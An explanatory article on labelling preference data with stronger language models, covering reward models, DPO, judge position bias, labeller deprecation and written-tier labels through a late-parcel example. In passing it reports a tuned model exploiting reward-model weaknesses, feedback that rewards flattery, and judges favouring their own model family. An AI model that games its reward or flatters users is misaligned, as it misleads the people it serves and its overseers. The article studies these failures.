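# Labelling preference data with a stronger language model: how reliable the labels are and how they fail

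## How preference labels train a model, and where a stronger model comes in

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a language model. By then the model can already write fluent text, and its developers use comparisons to steer which of many possible answers it gives. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. In the first such systems, people supplied the labels. Today another language model often does, usually one more capable than the model being trained, and it may have written the responses too. Labels produced this way are cheap, but their quality is harder to establish because it depends on how the mistakes affect training.

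Take an invented company that wants a small model to answer customer emails. It has GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write the training replies and rank them. A customer complains that a parcel is five days late, and GPT-3.5 produces three replies:

- Polite: "I'm so sorry about the wait. I know how frustrating this is, and your parcel will be with you tomorrow."
- Neutral: "Your parcel is at the Leeds depot. Delivery is now due on Thursday."
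- Rude: "Lots of parcels are late this week. Try reading the tracking page."

Ranking the replies in that order gives three preference pairs: polite over neutral, polite over rude, and neutral over rude. Each pair contains the prompt, a chosen response (the better one) and a rejected response (the worse one). The neutral reply is therefore rejected in the pair with the polite reply and chosen in the pair with the rude one.

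Suppose that Thursday is two days away and the depot is right. The polite reply then makes a false promise, and the support desk's manager would prefer the neutral one. The pair doesn't show this. It contains only two texts and a mark, with no reason given. The mark might reflect the apology, the extra length or something else.

### From labels to scores

In the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain why developers use comparisons. Qualities such as tone and politeness have no single correct text for a model to imitate, and most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But a comparison gives only a win or a loss, so training needs a rule that connects these results to a score.

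The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "beats". The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

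If the polite reply has a reward of 2, the neutral one 1 and the rude one −1, then the polite reply beats the neutral one with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, and the rude one with probability $\sigma(3)$, about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to all three would change neither. Only those differences can be learned from comparisons, and a reward of 2 has no meaning on its own.

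Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach one that produces a single number. Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(d_\phi)\big], \qquad \text{where } d_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs in the dataset. With rewards of 2 for the polite reply and 1 for the neutral reply, the loss on that pair is 0.31. Swapping the two rewards raises the loss to 1.31. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the rewards toward the order in the label.

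In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then acts as a stand-in for the people. The tuned model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. The full objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

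$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the tuned model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, from which tuning starts. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the tuned model can move far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, which is only an estimate.

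Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people who label preferences with a language model and keeps the rest of the training pipeline the same. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compares the two pipelines. The researchers gave a large Google model a text and two candidate responses, then read off the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They ran each comparison in both orders, because a labeller can favour a response for its position in the prompt. The result is a soft label, such as 60% to 40%, which gives the reward model more information than a label that only names the preferred response. They also observe that training a reward model on these labels is a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour into another. In another variant, they dropped the reward model and had the labeller rate every new response from 1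 to 10 during training.

### Direct preference optimization and beta

Many developers now skip the separate reward model altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best possible tuned model, $\pi^*$, takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward high reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also works in reverse, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

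$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

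Here $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began.

The loss depends on how much more the tuned model has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, both measured relative to the reference model. The larger this difference, the smaller the loss.

The polite-over-neutral pair shows the arithmetic. Whole replies have minute probabilities, so the table gives natural logarithms, with made-up values.

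| Reply | Reference model | Tuned model, partway through | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite (chosen) | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Neutral (rejected) | −36 | −37 | −1 |

At the start, the tuned model is identical to the reference model, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Partway through, with $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket comes to 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is 0.574, the loss has fallen to 0.554. The neutral reply is still 2.7 times as likely as the other reply, down from 55 times at the start. The DPO loss depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, so the loss on a pair can fall while the model is still more likely to write the rejected reply.

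The size of each update also varies. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights a pair by how badly the tuned model's implied rewards misorder its two responses, taking the label as correct. In the example, that weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.43. If the model had learned the correct order by this same margin and was then trained on a pair whose label was reversed by mistake, that pair would get a weight of 0.57, which is larger than the 0.43 it would get if labelled correctly.

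Beta controls how far the labels can move the model away from the reference model. In the exact solution above, the polite reply is one unit of reward ahead of the neutral reply, and the reference model favours the neutral reply 55 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the reward difference multiplies the polite reply's odds by 2.7, and the neutral reply stays ahead at about 20 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is roughly 22,000, and the polite reply wins by about 400 to 1. A small beta is therefore useful when the labels are right, but if the polite reply contains a false promise, the model will rarely give the true answer.

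How far DPO moves the model depends on the amount of training as well as on beta, because the loss for a pair with a clear winner keeps shrinking as the gap grows and never reaches zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open family of models, reports that scores on some tasks rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then stalled or dropped. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

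### Writing, judging and evaluating

None of these formulas includes a term for the labeller, so a strong model can do the labelling. It can also be used elsewhere in the process, which makes it easy to credit the wrong step for the results. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) names three roles. A teacher writes example answers for the small model to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning. A critic judges which of two responses is better. An evaluator compares the finished model's answers with another model's.

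An experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows why it helps to distinguish the teacher from the critic. Popular open datasets of the time used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. The researchers reproduced that recipe with several base models, using 10% of the prompts for imitation and the rest for AI feedback. The feedback raised win rates by more than ten percentage points for most of the models. But when they made GPT-4 the teacher and dropped the feedback step, imitation alone matched or beat the full pipeline for every base model they tried, so much of the feedback's apparent benefit had come from making up for a weak teacher.

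They deliberately used the same model as critic and evaluator so that the two sets of preferences would not conflict. They acknowledge that the win rate therefore measures how closely a tuned model follows the evaluator's preferences. The parcel company would have the same problem if it asked GPT-3.5 to mark the small model's replies. A high mark would show that the small model had learned to write replies that GPT-3.5 rates highly, but the support manager still wouldn't know whether those replies made false promises.

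A strong model can produce preference labels by judging replies or by writing them. For a judged label, the company shows GPT-3.5 the existing polite and neutral replies, asks which is better, and records the answer. For a written label, the company decides the ranking first, then asks GPT-3.5 for a polite reply, a neutral one and a rude one. The label comes from those instructions, and nobody compares the finished texts. A judged label goes wrong when the judge misreads or overvalues something in a reply. A written label can fail in two ways: the text doesn't follow its instruction, or it does but the instruction left out something that mattered. The false delivery date is an example of the second, since the reply is polite as instructed.

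Preference labels can also be based on the size of the model that wrote each response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) studies pairs in which the larger model's response is always chosen and the smaller model's is always rejected. The gap in quality between the two responses strongly predicted how much the tuned model improved, up to a point where the gains levelled off.

*Olmo 3* combined both kinds of label. For written labels, its developers took the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. For judged labels, they used GPT-4.1. Their starting model averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks. Training on written labels alone raised the average to 57.6, judged labels alone to 57.4, and both together to 60.4, so the model seems to have learned something from each kind that it didn't learn from the other.

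At first, upgrading the judge and the models that wrote the responses brought no gain over the team's older dataset (55.4 against 55.5). The developers suspect that the newer responses were nearly all good, which left little difference to learn from even with a better judge. Scores rose once they added responses from weaker models and always used the worst response as the rejected one. These benchmarks focus heavily on mathematics, code and knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about how a model handles apologies and delivery dates.

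### Where the practice came from, and how common it is

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels about harm, so they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and used them in two stages. In the first, a model used a principle to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and the team trained on the rewrites. In the second, the team gave a feedback model a conversation, one randomly drawn principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), and turned the probabilities it assigned to the two letters into a soft preference label. Under one principle, the better response was the one more typical of a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".

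This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People supplied the 135,296 labels for helpfulness, and the reward model was trained on both sets. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Soft labels, which record the probability that each response is the better one, worked much better than labels that only named a winner and a loser. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it gave one response a probability close to 100% every time, and models trained on those labels drifted toward extreme responses. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% fixed the problem.

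The labeller in Constitutional AI belonged to the same series as the model being trained. Using labels from a stronger outside model became routine with open datasets, especially *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). *UltraFeedback* gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four answers together, to keep its scoring consistent, and had to give a reason for each score. These are also judged labels, but the judge gives scores instead of choosing between answers. The scores yielded about 340,000 pairs, which small teams could download and use to run DPO without hiring annotators.

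In *Lecture 7* of the 2026 course that accompanies his RLHF textbook, Nathan Lambert says that AI feedback "became the default" after some early debate over whether it worked. Cost is the obvious reason. He estimates that a preference label costs one to ten dollars or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. Two years earlier, Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were about ten times cheaper.

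*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) also describes a growing reliance on AI preference data because human annotation is expensive. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a newer pipeline of a similar kind, has a large model do all the labelling. Its stated aim is to cut the cost of large experiments, not to replace human judgment altogether.

AI labels are standard in open research, but the leading companies use them alongside other sources of data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that human feedback still plays a central role in these companies' post-training, together with synthetic data generated from written constitutions. Lambert says that frontier labs guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no study has determined the right balance between human and synthetic data across all domains.

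### Whose preference, and what becomes of an error

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) compares $g$, the probability that a human evaluator prefers the first of two responses, with $\tilde g$, the probability that the AI labeller does. The AI labeller is biased wherever the two probabilities differ.

That definition covers some fairly harmless behaviour. For example, a labeller might copy human choices but flip one label in ten at random. If people favour a reply 80% of the time, this labeller favours it 74% of the time. The same reply still wins, and with enough pairs a model can still learn the right order. But if a labeller systematically favours replies that apologise, more pairs reinforce the error. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias.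 He presents this as folklore, and it needs testing.

It also matters whose preference $g$ represents. The customer with the late parcel may well like the warm reply at first. *Who's in Charge?* cautions that human feedback can itself encourage flattery, and that most preference datasets capture what people want in the moment and may miss their longer-term interests. A GPT-3.5 label could match the customer's preference, conflict with the support manager's, and favor a reply that is wrong about the parcel. *Too Good to Be Real?* compared the qualities that language models expect to attract readers with real engagement on online platforms, and found that preferences that were consistent among models did not necessarily carry over to people.

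Early evidence suggests that some flaws in the labels carry over into the trained model, while others may not. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long using their AI labels, the model began adding stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts, although no principle called for it. In the *Olmo 3* data, the chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones, in both judged and written pairs, and the developers report that models often learn this length bias along with the intended quality. Randomly flipped labels may largely cancel out during training.

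The parcel company therefore needs to find out how often GPT-3.5 picks the reply that the support manager would have picked. It also needs to find out whether the labels on which they differ lead the small model to promise delivery tomorrow for parcels that are due on Thursday.

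## Asking a strong model which of two responses is better

Small decisions about how the parcel company collects GPT-3.5's verdicts change the labels it will compare with the support manager's. For example, showing the same two replies in the opposite order sometimes reverses the verdict.

### From a prompt to a label

Lee and colleagues built their labelling prompt from four parts:

1. The preamble sets the task. Their plain version told the model that it was an expert rater and asked which of two summaries was better. Their detailed version first defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, in the style of instructions for human annotators.
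2. Worked examples, which are optional, show a text, two responses and the correct answer.
3. The pair to label comes next, along with the text or conversation that the two responses answer.
4. A closing text such as "Preferred Response=" leaves the model to fill in "1" or "2".

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers kept only the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", written here as $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and rescaled them with a softmax so that the two results add up to one:

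$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.56, "2" a probability of 0.24, and other tokens the remaining 0.20, then $p_1$ is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24), or 0.70.

The result, 0.70 against 0.30, is the soft label. The corresponding hard label, which names only the winner, is 1 against 0. A reward model can train on either kind by minimising

$$-\big[\,p_1 \log \sigma(d) + (1-p_1)\log \sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

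where $d$ is the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second. With a soft label of 0.70, this loss is lowest when $d$ is about 0.85, and pushing the rewards further apart raises it again. A hard label sets no such stopping point, however slight the labeller's preference was.

The wording of the question determines whether the model's pick is the preferred response. For harmless dialogue, Lee and colleagues asked which response was more harmful, so the model's pick is the rejected response. Anyone who reuses that prompt but treats the pick as the preferred response will train on reversed labels.

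They also tried having the model reason first. They replaced the prompt's closing text with a request to explain which response was better, added the model's explanation to the prompt, and then read off the probabilities as before. The explanations weren't always sound. In one case the model marked down a summary for claiming that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

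For the parcel company, the third part of the prompt matters most. The prompt has to include the tracking record, because GPT-3.5 can't tell from the customer's email and the two replies alone which of the two conflicting delivery dates is right.

Giving the labeller reference answers can make its labels more accurate. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, used gpt-3.5-turbo to label responses to Chinese and English prompts, and human evaluators checked 500 pairs from each main category. Excluding ties, the labels were right for 78% of pairs on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where picking a response at random would be right about half the time. The researchers then supplied reference answers. GPT-3.5 checked each response's final answer against the reference, and a correct response automatically beat an incorrect one. The model compared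 the reasoning only when both were correct. Accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice.

A question that seems open-ended can still include a fact that has a reference answer. In a reply to a complaint about a late parcel, for example, the date can be checked against the tracking record.

### Showing the pair in both orders

Suppose GPT-3.5 compares the polite reply (A) with the neutral one (B). It gives A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first but only 0.40 when A comes second, which leaves 0.60 for B. The reply that comes first gets the higher probability both times, an effect called position bias. Lee and colleagues dealt with it by averaging the two results, which here gives A 0.55.

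Converting 0.55 to a hard label records a win for A. The dataset no longer shows that the verdict flipped, and training treats the pair the same as one in which A scored 0.99 both times. Keeping the soft label does less damage. When a reward model scores the two replies equally, a soft label of 0.55 pushes their scores apart a tenth as strongly as a hard label would.

Even the soft label doesn't show whether the labeller preferred the same response in both orders. A pair that scored 0.56 in one order and 0.54 in the other also averages 0.55, but here the labeller slightly preferred A both times. Storing both raw scores takes almost no space and keeps the two cases distinct.

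The alternative is to discard every pair whose winner changes when the order of the responses is reversed. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had language models compare texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were for students to understand. Position bias occurred mostly in pairs that the teachers had ranked close together. Discarding inconsistent pairs therefore removes mainly close calls and leaves the obvious ones.

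For standard DPO, which takes hard labels, that seems a fair trade, because the close pairs would otherwise get full weight in training with labels not much better than chance. A reward model that accepts soft labels can keep those pairs, so averaging is the better choice there. Either way, the parcel company has a problem. Pairs that compare a polite reply with a rude one will survive any filter, but the company most needs reliable labels for pairs that compare a polite reply with a neutral one, and those are the pairs it is most likely to lose.

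Some developers filter by score instead. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe for a family of Chinese models. A judge rates each response to an open-ended prompt from 0 to 10, and the chosen response must score at least 8 and beat the rejected one by at least 2 points. They require this gap because judges' scores are unstable, so a smaller difference may not reflect a real difference in quality.

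None of these remedies catches an error that doesn't depend on order. If GPT-3.5 favours replies that apologise, the apologetic reply wins in both positions and the judgement looks consistent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* supports this, finding that a judge's overall consistency poorly predicted how well its ranking matched the teachers'. Consistency on pairs far apart in quality predicted that match much better, presumably because a judge that reverses its choice on those pairs is failing at easy comparisons.

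### What the prompt and the model's size changed

Lee and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 on PaLM 2, a Google model family now several generations old. For each task, they used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs to measure agreement, the share of pairs on which the labeller and people chose the same response. The table gives results for the largest model.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
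|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Plain, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Plain, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

The best prompt for each task beat the plain one by one to three percentage points. With samples of this size, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7 or 0.8 points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Reasoning helped with the plain prompt on all three tasks. Detailed instructions clearly helped only with summaries, which the researchers attributed to summary quality being harder to define.

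The drop to 69.8% with eight examples is too large to be chance. The researchers suspected that the model already understood the task and that the examples distracted it. To check whether they had picked a bad example, they tried ten random ones, one at a time, with the plain prompt. None did better than using no example.

Sampling 16 explanations per pair and averaging the resulting preferences didn't help either. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with the largest drop at the highest temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's wording is).

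The researchers measured the labeller's 78.0% only on summary pairs about which human annotators were highly confident, and those are easier. The figure therefore doesn't show that the labeller is as good as a person, even though it is above an earlier estimate of 73% to 77% for agreement between human annotators on this dataset.

The labeller's size affected agreement far more than the prompt's wording did. With the same prompt, agreement on summaries was 78.0% for the large labeller, 73.8% for the small one and 62.7% for the extra-small one. Position bias may explain part of the decline. When the order of the two responses was swapped, the large model chose the same position again for 18% of pairs, the small model for 21% and the extra-small model for 56%. Discarding these inconsistent pairs would have removed more than half of the extra-small model's dataset.

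The models favoured different positions. In cases where a model chose the same position after the two responses were swapped, the large model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the two smaller models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time.

### Position bias in newer models

Position bias is much weaker in the best current models, but it hasn't gone away. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges by showing each pair of responses in both orders and measuring how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, it was 19.2 points, so one position won about 69% of the comparisons. Cheaper versions of a good model can be much worse than the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was 12.5 points off. The researchers had predicted that three judges that reason before answering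 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) would all be under 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

That measure can make a judge look more reliable than it is. If half of a judge's unstable verdicts go to the response shown first and half to the one shown second, the first position's win rate is exactly 50%, however many verdicts flip. Judges look less reliable when the flips are counted, at least for long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2's verdicts flipped after the swap on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini's flipped on 78.7% of the pairs in another. The parcel replies are two sentences long, so the company can hope for fewer flips.

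The direction of position bias seems to vary, so a team can't look it up for its labeller and correct for it. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders on 795 pairs, and on all but one of them it was the second. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second, on 273 of 300 such pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed hardly any bias overall. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports the opposite for GPT-4o-mini, with the first response winning the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. That is a small sample, but the conflict suggests that the direction depends on the task or the prompt as well as the model. The safest course is to run both orders on the pairs that will be used for training.

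### Ties, rubrics and panels

A labeller that is allowed to answer "tie" on close calls can still change its preference when the order of the responses is swapped. *LLMAdBench* (2026) gave eight judges that option when they compared responses containing advertisements. After a swap, a stable judge should reverse its A and B verdicts and leave its ties alone. On average, 31.4% of verdicts failed this test, and even the most stable judge failed it 24.4% of the time. Without a version of the test that forbids ties, we can't tell whether the option reduced the failure rate.

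Ties are more useful when neither response should be preferred. Li and colleagues labelled two wrong answers as equal, so that the pair added nothing to the training loss. The parcel company could do the same when both replies give the wrong date. Otherwise the small model would learn to prefer whichever wrong reply sounded nicer.

Another approach is to score each response separately against a rubric, a written list of criteria and score levels. Neither response then comes first, but the order of items in the rubric can still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this position bias in the order of the scores and, when one prompt covers several criteria, in the order of the criteria. As a remedy, it tests rearranging the rubric so that each score appears equally often in each position. For a five-point scale, this takes ten versions of the rubric and therefore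 ten model calls per response, whereas comparing two responses directly in both orders takes two calls in total.

A third option is to use a panel of several judges. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite an earlier finding that several small judges from different model families can come closer to human ratings than a single large one, which makes sense if the judges make different mistakes. In their own study, five judges scored an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and one reported invented facts that no other judge found. A company using only that judge would not have seen the disagreement. The researchers also caution that judges can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a bias. For example, if every judge favours apologies, they may all choose the more polite reply even when the other is better.

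### Choosing the labeller

The results so far support using a strong labeller that the company has tested on its own pairs, with the responses shown in both orders. The labeller should also come from a different family than the tuned model, because models tend to favour text like their own. DeShong and colleagues checked for this without human labels. They measured how much higher a judge scored a model from its own family than one from another family, and compared that gap with the gap in scores from a judge related to neither model. No judge met their threshold for favouritism, though they tested only two tuned models and call their findings preliminary.

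Model labels usually cost so little that asking about each pair in only one order saves very little money. Lee and colleagues calculated that a GPT-4 label cost about 6 cents at 2023 prices, compared with 67 cents for a human label. For 10,000 pairs, that is about $600 against $6,700. The 6 cents covered two calls, one in each order, with about 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of explanation per call. Li and colleagues paid ¥0.32 for GPT-3.5 to label a prompt with nine responses, and estimated that people would cost around ¥150, although the 36 pairs those responses make would cost ¥227 at their own quoted rate of ¥6.3 a pair.

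How long the labeller will be available is a bigger concern. A provider can change the model behind a general name, so a company should request a dated version and record it with each label. Dated versions are eventually shut down too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo and the dated version behind it, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and September 28 for an older version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. The suggested substitute for gpt-3.5-turbo was GPT-5.6 Terra. A company starting the parcel project in December 2026 couldn't use GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's standard service, and one that had labelled its data with it in 2025 couldn't rerun any of the pairs there.

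Newer labelling models don't last much longer. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months, and GPT-4.1, which labelled the judged pairs for *Olmo 3*, on January 14, 2027. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but gave only three for GPT-4.1. It advises customers to run representative requests through both the old model and its replacement before switching. For anyone labelling preference data, this means labelling the same sample of pairs with both models while both still work. It also means saving the prompts, the explanations and the raw probabilities for both orders of the responses, since nobody can recover them later.

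A company can download an open-weight model and run it itself, which avoids the problem of shutdowns and keeps customers' emails in-house. Such a model may also judge nearly as well as a commercial one. DeShong and colleagues found that, on six of seven measures, the rankings of two open-weight judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, matched those of two commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges' rankings matched each other. No dental expert had graded the responses, so we don't know whether any of the four judges was right.

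A provider's terms can rule out using a model as a labeller even if it is otherwise suitable. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement lets customers own the output they receive but forbids them to use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain a similar ban. The definition of output covers whatever the model returns, including a label of "1" or "2".

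The agreement doesn't define "compete", so it's unclear whether a small model that answers one company's customer emails would count as competing. It does allow customers to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute them, and to fine-tune models through OpenAI's own services. A reward model that stays in-house might fit the first exception, but the model that writes the replies would not. The second exception is becoming less useful because OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

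These terms also change. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a version of the agreement that took effect on January 1, 2026. The parcel company should check the clause in the version that applies to it before paying for labels.

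## Having a strong model write the polite, neutral and rejected responses

The parcel company can avoid unstable verdicts by using written labels. It sends GPT-3.5 every customer email three times, asking first for a polite reply, then a plain, factual one, then a rude one. A script then ranks the replies by the instruction that produced each one. Position bias can't arise because the model never compares replies. Written labels also cost less, because writing three replies takes three calls, and judging all three pairs in both orders would take six more.

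The drawback is that a reply keeps its rank whatever it turns out to contain, including a false promise of delivery tomorrow.

There seems to be no published preference dataset with polite, neutral and rejected tiers. The closest work grades other kinds of text. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) uses five levels from very polite to very rude, with neutral in the middle, but it grades the questions put to a model, not the model's replies. *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (2018) uses requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange that people had scored for politeness, but these are divided into polite and rude classes, with no neutral class.

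*Mind Your Tone* offers two ideas worth borrowing. It defines neutral as having no "please", insults or bossy commands. It also sets the tone in a phrase before the question, such as "Can you kindly consider the following problem", and leaves the question unchanged. The content therefore stays the same at every level of politeness, unlike in the three parcel replies.

### Three tiers, three pairs

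The three pairs don't contribute equally to training, although DPO gives each a weight of 0.5 at the start. The neutral reply is the worse one when paired with the polite reply and the better one when paired with the rude reply, so the two updates to its probability cancel. Training therefore begins by making the polite reply more likely and the rude reply less likely.

Later the weights drift apart. Let $a$ be the margin by which the tuned model's implied reward puts polite above neutral, and $b$ the margin by which it puts neutral above rude. The margin between polite and rude is then $a + b$, and the weights are:

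$$\text{polite over neutral: } \sigma(-a) \qquad \text{neutral over rude: } \sigma(-b) \qquad \text{polite over rude: } \sigma(-(a+b))$$

With the rewards used earlier (2, 1 and −1), $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, so the weights are 0.27 for polite over neutral, 0.12 for neutral over rude and 0.05 for polite over rude. The first pair now counts more than five times as much as the last. Once the model ranks polite above neutral and neutral above rude, the polite-over-rude pair adds little.

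The texts, not this arithmetic, make $b$ grow faster than $a$. A rude reply differs from the others in many ways (it blames the customer, gives orders and answers nothing), and a model can reject it by learning any one of them. A good polite reply and a good neutral reply differ only in warmth, so the model has to learn about warmth to tell them apart.

The small model would also hardly ever write the rude reply itself. Suppose that before tuning, it answers 1,000 complaints with 600 neutral replies, 399 polite ones and one rude one. Training it to prefer polite replies over neutral ones could change 600 replies, whereas even perfect training against rudeness would change only one.

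An experiment with a small model supports narrowing the gap as training goes on. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) first had Mistral-7B judge its own answers, but it gave about 80% of them 4 out of 5, so most could not be ranked against each other. They then prompted it to write one response worth 10 out of 10 and another worth 3, and labelled the one with the higher requested score as chosen. According to a separate reward model, average quality rose with the requested score, though individual pairs could still be the wrong way round.

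They trained in three rounds, raising the rejected score from 3 to 5 and then to 7 (the last score is 9 in their text but 7 in their tables). The final model had a length-corrected win rate of 25.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. When the rejected score stayed at 3, the win rate was 23.4% after one round and only 23.7% after three. The two versions scored almost the same on a second benchmark, MT-Bench. A two-point gain for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak evidence, but it is in the direction expected from the weights.

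For the parcel company, I expect a small share of rude replies to be enough, with most of the budget going to pairs that rank a polite reply above a neutral one.

### Training learns whatever differs

The two responses in a pair don't have to be good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested this by filtering UltraFeedback to responses from models weaker than the ones to be trained. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training the same starting model with DPO on those chosen responses paired with the rejected ones raised the average slightly, to 64.5.

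They then tried this at full scale, training an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model matched Tülu 3, a strong open model of the time, on average across 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3 started from the same model, but its preference data came from much larger models and cost about $10,000 to score with GPT-4o. The chosen responses could be a little worse than what the starting model could already write, but not much worse.

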